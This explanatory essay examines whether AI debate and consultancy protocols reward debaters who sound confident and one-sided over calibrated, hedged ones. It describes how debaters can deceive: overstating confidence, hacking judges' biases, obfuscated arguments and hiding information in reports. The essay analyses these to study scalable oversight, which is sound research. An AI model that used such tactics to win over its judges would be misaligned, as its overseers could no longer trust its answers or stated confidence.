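# Do AI debates reward confident one-sided arguers over hedged reasoning?

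## How debate and consultancy work, and what counts as hedged reasoning

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their overseers. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, or for and against one answer, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, decides which made the better case. Developers can then train the systems on those decisions, which makes habits that win debates more common. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer without an opponent. In both methods, a judge's reaction to an argument can become a reward, so one worry is that judges may favor arguers who sound sure and press one side over those who weigh the evidence and admit doubt.

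### Why overseers need help

A common way to train AI assistants is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the assistant learns to produce outputs that this second model rates highly. This works as long as people can recognize a good output. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which introduced debate, explains why they sometimes can't. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. They cannot demonstrate a robot's backflip, but they can see whether the robot landed it. On harder tasks even judging the result can fail, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person checking it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a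 model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. People also rely on prior beliefs and biases that a capable system may learn to exploit, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) discusses as judge hacking.

Irving and colleagues proposed having a second AI system look for flaws in the first system's answer. Since the critic may also be wrong, the first system can reply, the critic can respond, and they continue until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle. In their example, about where to go on holiday, Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge working alone might not have thought of either point. The method depends on the paper's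 central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in any given setting as a question for experiment.

The theoretical support for debate is an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In the analogy, a program that can run only quick checks replaces the human judge. If the program inspects one proposed answer, it can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. If it judges a debate between two perfect players, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play at turn-limited Go. The debate follows only one path through the tree of possible arguments, but that path can stand in for the whole tree because strong opponents chose it. Such debates are narrow by design. In a debate over whether to choose Bali or Alaska, the debaters do not list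 Bali's beaches, Alaska's summer weather and every other relevant consideration, and a debater who drops one argument for another loses.

### One question under both protocols

Michael and colleagues ran debate and consultancy on questions about science fiction stories, mostly with human debaters standing in for future AI systems. For example, the question might be why a captain turned the ship around, with two possible answers: fuel was running low (correct) or a secret order had arrived (incorrect).

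Both debaters can read the whole story, which averages about 28,000 characters, but the judge can't and starts with only the question and the two answers. Each debater is randomly assigned one answer and must defend it, whether or not it believes it. The judge first gives a probability for each answer, normally close to 50-50, and the debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge comments, asks questions and updates the probabilities, which the debaters can see, and each debater replies. Each turn can be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the judge knows are verbatim. For example, the debater for the secret order might quote a line in which the captain locks the radio room, and the opponent might reply by quoting the next paragraph, where the captain reads the fuel gauge and swears. The judge decides when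 to stop, and the final probabilities are the verdict.

The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is zero. A judge who continues twice and stops at 80% for the fuel answer scores about −0.42. Each debater scores log₂ of the judge's final probability for its own answer, so the fuel side scores about −0.32 and the secret order side about −2.32.

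The two formulas look alike but reward different things. The judge's is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a judge scores best on average by reporting its beliefs honestly. A debater scores higher the more probability it can get the judge to put on its assigned answer, whatever the debater itself believes. The debater also submits only prose, so it gives no probability of its own that anyone could later check against the facts.

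Consultancy keeps the story, the question and the judge, but removes one of the experts. The remaining expert, the consultant, is randomly assigned to argue for either the fuel or the secret order. Judge and consultant alternate, and the consultant gets twice the length so that the judge can read as much per round as in debate. The judge again ends by giving probabilities. If the consultant is assigned the secret order, the paragraph about the fuel gauge may never come up unless the judge's questions lead to it. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case of RLHF, in which the model is wrong half the time and argues its case anyway. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) considers consultancy a weak baseline for that reason, which matters when interpreting results where debate beats it.

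Other experiments change the details. Kenton and colleagues used AI models in every role and set a default length of three rounds. Carro and colleagues hid no source text. They had one AI model argue both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, in turns of at most 100 words. The judges were lay readers and weaker models, who picked a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In two other variants, open debate and open consultancy, the main arguer chooses which answer to defend.

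### What "hedged" can mean

People who suspect that debate favours bold arguers over careful ones usually have several properties in mind at once. Expressed confidence is how certain a speaker sounds or claims to be. One-sidedness means giving only the points in favour of a conclusion, whereas a two-sided argument also mentions points against it. The number of independent considerations is how many separate reasons support or oppose the conclusion, and two reasons that would fail together count as one. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true.

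Suppose two engineers predict whether a bridge will open by June. One writes that it certainly will, because the steel has arrived, the crew is experienced, the money is in place and the winter was mild. All four reasons support the same conclusion, but few building projects justify certainty. The other writes that the chance is about 60%, because this contractor finished 12 of its last 20 bridges on time. That is a single-thesis argument and ignores the steel and the weather, but if the contractor's record is a fair guide, forecasts made this way will come true about as often as the engineer says they will. Modest wording doesn't make a forecast accurate. An engineer who said "perhaps, fifty-fifty" about every bridge from a firm that never ran late would be off by 50 percentage points.

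Unlike the rest, calibration can only be seen across many claims. Someone who makes 100 claims at 90% confidence and gets 70 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Michael and colleagues measured their judges' calibration this way, sorting the probabilities into ten-point bins and averaging the gaps between stated confidence and actual accuracy. This matters for debate because a judge reading one argument can notice its tone, check whether it mentions the other side and roughly count its reasons, but can't tell from the argument alone whether the arguer's 60% is well calibrated.

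Psychologists measure something close to the number of considerations with a coding scheme called integrative complexity, which Tetlock (1984) describes. They score letters, diaries and speeches for differentiation, which is roughly how many dimensions of an issue the writer distinguishes, and for integration, which is how far the writer connects them. Neither score depends on whether the writer turned out to be right, since testing that requires collecting predictions and waiting for the outcomes.

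### Foxes and hedgehogs

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind that 1984 paper, spent some two decades doing so. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he used a distinction between hedgehogs and foxes that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin had taken from the Greek poet Archilochus. Hedgehogs interpret events through a favourite theory, while foxes draw on many ideas and tolerate ambiguity. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, report that the study covered 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and had collected 82,361 forecasts by 2003. Tetlock's later summary gives some 28,000 predictions. The two counts roughly agree if each prediction consisted of three probabilities, such as the chances that a trend would get better, stay the same or get worse.

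Tetlock sorted the experts by questionnaire. *Quiz*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reproduces the 13 items with weights rescaled from the book's appendix, giving totals from −54 (pure hedgehog) to 54 (pure fox). In the heaviest item, worth 7 points, people read an explanation of Berlin's distinction and place themselves. Agreeing that one can usually see how both sides of a conflict could be right adds 5. Disliking questions with many possible answers subtracts 6, and making important decisions "quickly and confidently" subtracts 4. Because the scale combines confidence, two-sidedness and a taste for simple explanations into one number, a difference in accuracy between foxes and hedgehogs cannot show which of these was responsible. The scale also relies on what people report about their own thinking.

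Tetlock scored forecasts on calibration and on discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. A forecaster who always quotes the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination. According to Collins, foxes did better than hedgehogs on both measures in *Expert Political Judgment*. A second Overcoming Bias post, *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, puts the results on one scale, where the average expert scores zero and higher is better. Foxes scored 0.015, random guessing −0.01 and hedgehogs −0.025. A cautious extrapolation of past trends scored 0.035 and the best statistical models 0.07, so foxes were good only by the standards of the field. Hedgehogs did worse inside their own specialities than outside them.

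Weighing many considerations could also make forecasts worse. When Tetlock asked experts to work through alternative scenarios before forecasting, hedgehogs dismissed the ones that did not fit their views and were as accurate as before, while foxes took too many scenarios seriously and became less accurate. Tschoegl and Armstrong mention a related error, which is that Tetlock could get more foxes than hedgehogs to give probabilities that added up to more than one.

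The two groups also explained themselves differently, as Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner recounted in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). Hedgehogs kept arguing towards a preferred conclusion, used "moreover" more than "however", and were much more likely to call something certain or impossible. Foxes talked in probabilities, readily said "maybe", and often changed direction with "although" or "but". This is decent evidence of how more accurate forecasters tended to write at the time. It does not show that adding "however" to an argument makes it more accurate, and a system that learned foxes' vocabulary without their habits would be no more accurate.

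In Tetlock's data, more famous experts were slightly less accurate. Tschoegl and Armstrong report his explanation that single-minded, combative hedgehogs make the best television, especially when they debate each other, whereas a debate between foxes dissolves into "a miasma of nuance". In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock later told Knowledge at Wharton that an expert who wants media attention should not be diffident. The resemblance to AI debate is uncomfortable, but a television producer wants viewers, whereas the judge in the ship example loses points for ending up confident in the wrong answer. Whether that penalty is enough to make judges prefer foxes is an empirical question, and Tetlock's data can't settle it because his forecasters worked alone and weren't persuading anyone in particular.

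The economist John Cochrane, in *In Defense of the Hedgehogs*, argued that hedgehogs, who hold to a few clear principles, are poor at predicting what will happen but fairly good at predicting what a given policy would do. Gardner and Tetlock replied, in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), that this deserved a test but would be hard to test, because a forecaster whose conditional prediction fails can always say that nobody enacted quite the right policy. They more readily granted that hedgehogs predict a disproportionate share of the big surprises, though with many false alarms. In the same exchange, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita objected to treating the two styles as mutually exclusive and thought a hybrid would forecast best. He seems right that the styles can overlap, since someone can like a strong organising theory and still look for contrary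 opinions.

Tschoegl and Armstrong's defence of hedgehogs comes closest to the logic of debate. Someone who consults one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic one learns the range of plausible outcomes and loses little accuracy, since the average hedgehog forecast in Tetlock's data was close to the average fox forecast. One-sided advocates can therefore be useful if they come in opposing pairs and the reader weighs their arguments. But Tschoegl and Armstrong add that advocates should believe what they argue, citing experiments in which sincere advocates provoked more thought about opposing views than appointed devil's advocates did. Debaters who are assigned a side often don't meet that condition.

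### An accurate judge and an honest debater

If two committed hedgehogs can leave a reader well informed, then a debate can succeed even when the debaters behave badly. In the ship example, one debater is told to argue for a falsehood, and the debate succeeds if the judge recognises it as false. Judges in Michael and colleagues' human debates got the answer right 84% of the time, against 74% in consultancy, even though one debater in every pair defended the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that selecting AI debaters for how often they won raised judges' accuracy, although nothing in the selection directly rewarded honesty. Michael and colleagues also describe at least one debate in which even the person defending the correct answer decided that an intentional lie was the best move.

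The opposite failure is just as easy to imagine. A system reports the 60% confidence it believes the evidence supports, the judge mistakes this for weakness, and a bolder opponent wins with the wrong answer. A question may also be too hard, in which case an honest debater would say so. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward this admission if the debater could successfully argue that its ignorance was justified, though the judge would then have an honest response but no answer to the question.

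Irving and colleagues intended their 2018 proposal to produce both honesty and accuracy. Its debaters choose what to argue for and may choose the same answer. They hoped that at equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy, both would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. Assigning sides was a way to test this. If a debater told to be honest beats every possible liar, then honesty is the winning strategy, and training should find it. The inference is sound, but experiments test only some of the possible liars, and defending the correct answer is much less demanding than stating it with the right amount of doubt. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that they prompted existing models to debate and trained none of them, so they present judge accuracy as a proxy for how useful debate would be as a training signal.

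How much the gap matters depends on what people use debate for. An overseer who runs a debate to check one decision needs a correct verdict and can tolerate two shameless advocates. Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method, and they noted that a trained system can state its answer without debating when someone uses it. The person reading that answer has no opponent to challenge it, and the system will express as much or as little doubt as its past judges taught it to.

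## The case that debate rewards sounding certain

Judges can teach a system to express doubt only if they sometimes reward it for doing so. There is a simple argument that they won't if the debater is assigned a side and rewarded for winning.

### Why an assigned advocate has no reason to hedge

Let p be the probability that the judge ends up putting on a debater's assigned answer. A developer might reward the debater for a win, meaning a p above one half, or set the reward to p itself, or to log₂ p as Michael and colleagues did. None of these rewards depends on the debater's own confidence in the answer, so a debater who privately gives it a 30% chance has the same incentive to persuade the judge as one who gives it 90%. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a call for psychologists and others to study the human side of debate, say that the debaters are "trained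 only to win the game" and have no motive to tell the truth apart from the judge's verdict.

With two possible answers, the judge's probabilities add up to one, so any probability one debater loses goes to its opponent. Suppose the debater arguing for fuel in the ship example admits that the locked radio room is odd, and the judge moves five percentage points to the secret order. The opponent can then also quote the admission in the next turn. A human expert who admits doubt may benefit later, because people learn to trust that expert's claims of certainty. A debater can't build up that kind of record if the judge knows nothing about its earlier debates.

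A concession might still help a debater if it made the judge trust the rest of the argument more. But a good advocate would then concede whichever point gained the most trust for the least damage to its case, which may not be the point it doubts.

The form of the reward affects how much a debater gains by persuading the judge further. A simple win-or-lose reward gives nothing extra for raising the judge's probability from 60% to 90%, although a debater unsure where the judge stands would still want a margin. A reward equal to the judge's probability rises with every additional point. The logarithmic reward gives the strongest incentive to the debater with the weaker case. Raising the judge's probability from 30% to 40% adds 0.42 to the reward, while raising it from 70% to 80% adds only 0.19.

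### 70% against 95%

Suppose two debaters have read the same evidence, which makes answer A 70% likely. Debater A honestly reports 70%. Debater B, assigned to argue for answer B, claims to be 95% sure of it. The judge can't see the evidence and averages the two debaters' log-odds for answer A, where the log-odds of a probability x are ln(x / (1 − x)).

Debater A's 70% becomes ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. Debater B's claim leaves 5% for answer A, which becomes ln(0.05 / 0.95), or −2.94. The average is −1.05, which converts back to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^1.05), or about 26%, for A. The honest debater loses even though the evidence favored its answer. If debater B had honestly said 30% for its own answer, both debaters would have reported 70% for A, and so would the judge.

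| Debater A's claim for A | Debater B's claim for B | Judge's probability for A |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 70% | 95% | 26% |
| 95% | 30% | 87% |
| 95% | 95% | 50% |

Debater B does better by claiming 95% than by being honest, whatever A does. Exaggerating raises the judge's probability for B from 30% to 74% if A is honest, and from 13% to 50% if A exaggerates too. Debater A has the same incentive. If both exaggerate, the judge ends up at 50%, where a judge with no information would have started.

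The debaters also have no reason to stop at 95%. If Debater A claimed 99% against B's 95%, the judge would return to about 70%. The judge would then hold the right belief, but only because A had overstated its own by 29 points, and B could respond by claiming 99.9%.

This also hurts the judge's score. If answers with this much support are right 70% of the time, a judge who reports 26% scores −1.49 on average under Michael and colleagues' scoring rule, leaving out its penalty for extra rounds. A judge who ignored both debaters and stayed at 50% would score −1, and one who reported 70% would score −0.88. So with one honest debater and one exaggerator, the judge would have done better to skip the debate.

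All of this assumes that the judge treats stated confidence as the sincere estimate of an equally well-informed expert. Averaging in log-odds also makes the result worse, because it gives extreme claims a lot of weight. A judge who took the plain average of 70% and 5% would arrive at 37.5%, and even a claim of complete certainty from B would only lower that to 35%, though the honest debater would still lose. A judge who knows that B was told what to argue has an obvious reason to discount the 95%, and defenders of debate rely on judges doing so. The numbers are also a simplification, since debaters mostly write prose and a judge has to decide how much weight to give "clearly" or "probably".

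### Consultancy and forced choices

A consultant with an assigned side has the same incentive, and no opponent makes the opposite claim. Suppose a judge starts at 50-50 and averages that with the consultant's claim, again in log-odds. A consultant who claims 95% for B brings the judge to 81% for B, while one who honestly says 30% brings the judge to 40%. In the debate, a second exaggerator pulled the judge back to the middle, but in consultancy only the judge's own questions can do that, and the judge may not know what to ask.

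If the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and is equally persuasive either way, the judge should become more confident but no more accurate. Carro and colleagues found roughly this pattern with human judges, whose accuracy was 51% before consultancy and 49% after it, while their confidence rose. This fits the argument but does not show that the consultant's tone was responsible, because a one-sided selection of facts could have had the same effect even if presented modestly.

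Forced choices add to the pressure to sound certain. If the judge must pick one answer, a case that deserves 71% confidence and a case that deserves 99% earn the same verdict, so a system trained on verdicts gets no signal about the difference. Michael and colleagues solved this for the judge by allowing it to report a probability. But the debater still has instructions to defend one answer, and "probably A, for several weak reasons" is awkward to defend.

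Suppose five independent considerations each multiply the odds of A by 1.2. Any one of them moves a judge from 50% to about 55%, and all five together move the judge to 71%. The opponent can pick any of the five and truthfully say that it proves almost nothing. Even refuting one outright should lower the judge's confidence only to 67%. But if the debate narrows to a single point of disagreement, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei intended, the judge examines one weak consideration and never weighs all five together. A single-thesis argument loses less in this format because the disputed point is the whole argument.

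Experimenters sometimes deliberately rule out the middle position. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI debaters accuse different suspects in a detective story, and the judge had to name one of the two. Even the opening speeches, which were supposed only to describe the case, presented facts chosen to favour the speaker's side. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to one consistent line of reasoning because they worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards a shared position. This precaution is sensible if the aim is to test a judge against two distinct cases, but it also means that the instructions are partly responsible when such a debate contains little hedging.

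Irving and Askell's proposal is less restrictive than debate with assigned sides because it allows ties, which assigned sides rule out. They expect ties to be common between strong debaters if honesty wins, since disagreeing with a true statement would then be a losing move.

### How much depends on the judge

Logic alone establishes that these rewards don't depend on what the debater believes, and that two debaters who must defend incompatible answers can't both be sincere in claiming 95%. But the worked example assumed that sounding certain raises the judge's probability, which depends on how judges respond. If judges disliked bluster, the same reward would push debaters towards "perhaps" and "on balance". Those words would be no better calibrated than the bluster, since the debaters would have chosen them for their effect.

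Irving and Askell focus on how debate depends on its judges, though they do not single out confidence. They argue that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. It helps a strong judge with reasoning that no judge could have come up with alone, but it makes a weak judge's biases worse, because the best strategy against such a judge may be a convincing falsehood. They suspect that debate works only above some threshold of judge ability, but they call this only an intuition and leave open which side of the threshold people are on. They hope to find or train "superjudges", similar to the "superforecasters", amateurs whom Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found to be unusually accurate. They also want trained models to express uncertainty on questions that people can't judge reliably, but the reward for winning does not encourage models to do so.

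*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) concerns debates that break a claim into smaller and smaller subclaims. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. Debaters can't plan around random misreadings, but if a judge reliably gives ten extra points to whoever sounds sure, they can learn in training to exploit that in every debate. Voudouris and co-authors therefore want protocols tested against the worst claims a debater could steer towards. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their own debates, which use fixed statements, measure only average performance.

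Voudouris and co-authors suggest that diverse juries might help. If seven judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is right 71% of the time, but this falls to 29% if each judge is right only 40% of the time. Judges who share a weakness for confident speakers do not make independent errors, so adding more of them achieves little. Carro and colleagues saw something similar with AI judges. When all the judges on a panel used the same model and most shared a false belief, voting preserved the error and larger panels did not fix it.

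Supporters of debate also raise these concerns. Irving, one of the method's inventors, co-wrote *AI alignment is a human problem*, which lists biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* includes "good human input" among the conditions that must hold for debate to make a system safe.

Liu and colleagues give the most direct evidence that style can sway human judges when the case stays much the same. They rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit judges' anchoring (the pull of early information), preference for long answers, respect for jargon or failure to notice fallacies. Across 369 participants, who each judged one debate, the rewritten side gained 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. They rewrote the speeches of the culprit's accuser in some debates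 and of the innocent suspect's accuser in others, so the gain came from style rather than from arguing the correct side.

This only partly supports the worry. A confident tone was not one of the four styles, and none of the four had a statistically significant effect by itself. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it, so 8.6 points is a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary rhetoric, though perhaps a fair one for rhetoric that training has selected. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, which is a larger problem because debate is supposed to protect against padding and fallacies by letting the opponent point them out.

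Developers can also tell the judge to disregard style, though the judge may not be able to do so. For example, the instructions for an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) include "Ignore persuasive language."

Debaters can also exploit a judge's weaknesses without sounding certain, by staying vague enough to avoid refutation. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points to earlier human experiments at OpenAI in which malicious debaters could win by using ambiguous language.

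Confidence also matters less when the judge can check what a debater says. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate about how fast a quantum computer could solve a famously hard class of logic problems. The dishonest debater flatly claimed that a fast algorithm existed. The honest one said that nobody had proved an answer, but that the problem very probably takes exponential time. Every judge sided with the hedged answer after the honest debater pointed out a contradiction in the supposed algorithm, whose probabilities did not add up to one. Irving and Askell offer this as an illustration and warn against treating it as data.

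AI judges can do the same kind of checking. In one example from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a judge working alone tried a faulty program on the sample inputs and one trivial case, then approved it. When given a critic's objection, the judge worked through the reasoning, built a new test that neither debater had run, and rejected the program. *When does debate help a weak judge?* advises developers to find out whether a judge treats a critique as a reason to verify or simply accepts it as testimony. The 70% and 95% example is about a judge who accepts testimony.

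At the other extreme, Irving and Askell imagine a coin flip that both debaters have seen and the judge has not. The judge can't check the result, so the debaters can only offer assurances. A question that depends on several weak reasons falls between the coin flip and the quantum algorithm. The judge may be able to check each reason but must still weigh them together, and no single fact will show that a debater who says 95% is overconfident when the reasons together support 70%.

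## The case that an opponent makes false certainty costly

A debater who claims 95% confidence in a weak answer benefits only if nobody shows the judge what is wrong with it. Defenders of debate expect the opponent to do so. They argue that a bold claim is easy for the opponent to attack, so a debater who expects a reply will claim only what it can defend.

### Why an overclaim is easy to attack

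Irving and colleagues base their case on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A lie has to fit everything else the judge might find out, so defending it tends to require more lies. They illustrate this with a game in which two players see a photo of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. Each player may reveal one pixel, and can't lie about it. If the honest player points out the cat's green eye, the liar might say that the green is a blade of grass. The honest player can then reply that a blade of grass would continue above or below that spot. The players can also keep each other honest without revealing anything. If Alice lies about a pixel's color, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he keeps quiet, he is in effect admitting that she is right. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in informal games between people who knew how to play, but they left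 formal experiments for later.

Exaggeration carries a similar risk. Suppose the debater arguing for fuel in the ship example writes that nothing in the story suggests another reason for turning around. The opponent quotes the line about the locked radio room, and the judge starts to doubt the rest of the debater's case. The same quotation would weaken the case less if the debater had only called fuel the main reason.

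Whether the exaggeration helps the debater depends on how often the opponent exposes it. If it gains 10 percentage points when unanswered and loses 30 when exposed, it helps on average only when the chance of exposure is below 25%.

This reasoning also suggests an answer to the problem of several weak reasons. Irving and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. A debater who says that each of five considerations multiplies the odds by 1.2 has already admitted that each one proves little, so the opponent gains nothing by pointing this out. The debater can state the total, 71% starting from even odds, and the opponent then has to dispute one of the five numbers or show that two of the considerations are really the same. Irving and colleagues think this works perfectly when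 considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, as the log-odds of independent considerations do. They are unsure whether it works in general, and they warn that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

Their only machine experiment suggests that a lie is easier to beat when the liar must commit to it. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, each revealing three pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. The honest side won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. This is encouraging for anyone who wants bold claims to be risky. However, the classifier read no prose, so the experiment tested the choice of evidence and not the effect of tone.

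The threat of exposure is less of a deterrent to a debater that is already losing. Suppose the judge gives its answer a 30% probability, and a reckless claim has a one-in-four chance of raising that to 55% but otherwise lowers it to 10%. On average the claim lowers the probability to about 21%, so a debater rewarded according to that probability should avoid it, but one rewarded only for winning should take the gamble because it would otherwise lose for certain. Irving and colleagues foresaw this problem and suggested that graded scores might help, though they would make the judge's task harder.

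### Two advocates and one judge

A second argument is that debaters will be one-sided, but neither needs to be balanced if the transcript as a whole is, because the judge weighs the two sides. Similarly, a defence lawyer doesn't present the prosecution's case, but the court can still hear both cases.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied when this division of labour works in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. In their model, people who want to influence a decision can hide facts but can't forge them. A sceptical decision maker can sometimes learn everything from one such person. For example, a used-car seller with a good service record will show it, so a buyer should assume the worst of a seller who shows none. But the buyer has to know that service records exist and what the seller wants. A less sophisticated buyer learns only what somebody chooses to reveal.

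Milgrom and Roberts found that competition doesn't generally protect an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision maker. It can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, and the decision maker may then need little or no prior knowledge or strategic skill. A debate between two answers looks like this case, because a fact that hurts one side helps the other, which then has a reason to reveal it. In consultancy, there is no opponent to do this. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate's advantage over consultancy also weakens when judges can read the source passage themselves, which suggests that opponents help partly by revealing hidden evidence.

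Debaters may not need to prove everything they say. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, showed that when speakers have conflicting preferences, a decision maker can reach the right conclusion with surprisingly little provability. Some of what the debaters say must still be provable, such as a verified quotation, and a debater's statement that it feels 95% sure doesn't qualify.

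*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a different reason for using opposing advocates, which is to motivate the search for evidence. As *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains the model, an employer wants to know the arguments for and against changing a policy but can base pay only on the final decision. A single investigator who earns a bonus for a change in either direction will stop after finding evidence for one side, since contrary evidence would cancel it out. If the bonus rewards leaving the policy alone, the investigator can earn it by doing nothing. The employer can solve this problem by hiring two advocates and paying each only when the decision goes that advocate's way. For example, suppose each search costs 1 and independently succeeds half the time. An advocate who searches wins when that search succeeds and the other fails, which happens a quarter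 of the time, so any reward above 4 makes searching worthwhile.

Beniers and colleagues note that if one advocate finds evidence early, the other can at best restore the status quo, and will stop searching unless doing so is also rewarded. Similarly, suppose debater A claims 95% confidence in an answer that deserves 70%. Debater B could talk the judge down to 70%, but gains nothing by doing so if only winning counts. A's exaggeration may therefore go uncorrected when A's answer is right.

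These models are a good argument for letting advocates select facts, but a much weaker defence of overstated certainty. In Beniers and colleagues' version, advocates either have hard evidence or don't, and can't forge or conceal it, so the model doesn't include a debater who describes weak evidence as overwhelming.

### What the judge should do with two claims of 95%

A judge who knows that both debaters will claim 95% whatever the evidence should ignore the numbers. By Bayes' rule, a statement raises the probability of an answer only if the statement is more likely when the answer is right than when it is wrong. If debaters always say 95%, the claim is equally likely either way, and a judge who started at 50% should stay there. The numbers would no longer cause the honest debater in the earlier example to lose to the exaggerator.

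The content of the arguments can still change the judge's view. Suppose the judge thinks a passage in which the captain reads the fuel gauge and swears would appear in 60% of stories where fuel is the right answer and 15% of those where it isn't. Because the passage is four times as likely if fuel is right, it should raise the judge's probability for that answer from 50% to 80%, however confidently or timidly the debater presents it.

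The opponent's silence is also evidence that an argument is sound. Suppose half of all arguments of a certain kind contain a serious error, and that an opponent exposes 80% of these errors and never invents one. An argument that survives is then about 83% likely to be sound. If the opponent catches only 10% of errors, the figure is about 53%, barely above the 50% chance before the debate. Even when the opponent exposes a flaw, this helps only if the judge recognises it as one, as Liu and colleagues point out.

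Even a judge who does all this well protects only the verdict. If the judge ignores stated confidence, a debater faces no penalty for claiming 95%, so training does nothing to remove the habit and may even reinforce it. A judge used to hearing 95% from everyone may take 70% as a sign that the debater doubts its own case. An honest debater would then have to inflate its number to avoid being misunderstood.

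Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can choose which true claims to present and how to frame them. In their mathematical model, a debater reports a series of probabilities, and the judge rejects a disputed report only if it is off by more than a set tolerance. The debater can therefore bias many reports slightly and still win. The researchers studied debaters who use this freedom to pass on hidden information. They did not study overclaiming, but small exaggerations could escape rejection in the same way.

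### When neither side can find the flaw

The refutation argument assumes that the opponent can find the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this assumption often fails. They ran debates on physics problems with human debaters and judges, and changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a new trick. For example, they introduced cross-examination to stop debaters from shifting between meanings of an ambiguous statement. The opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement, so the copy doesn't know how the debate continued. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could stand in for the copy.

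Barnes and Christiano had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, long arguments for a false conclusion in which both sides know there must be a mistake but neither knows where. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of smaller primes which are extremely hard to find. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which without making progress on finding the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is unusually hard. They were more worried that they could build less conspicuous versions for every physics question they had been studying.

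In general, a debater can defend a false claim F by choosing a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but the opponent can't tell which. The debater then defends each of these claims the same way, with another uncertain statement, which gives four claims, again with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and only one is false. A judge who checked 50 at random would have about a 5% chance of finding it.

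An honest opponent can only say that each step is very probably right and that one of them must be wrong. This answer is well calibrated but sounds like an excuse, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. In one honest physics argument that Barnes and Christiano mapped, the debaters' widest disagreement over any final step was roughly 100% against 96% confidence. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. The dishonest debater expressed the doubt in that case, so a rule that simply favoured hedging would have helped the dishonest side.

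Refutation also does little to prevent slight overclaiming. If a claim is 98% likely to be true and one debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%, the exaggerator will be closer to the actual outcome 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that training debaters to maximise their chance of winning would encourage dishonesty in such cases, and they switched to a proper scoring rule.

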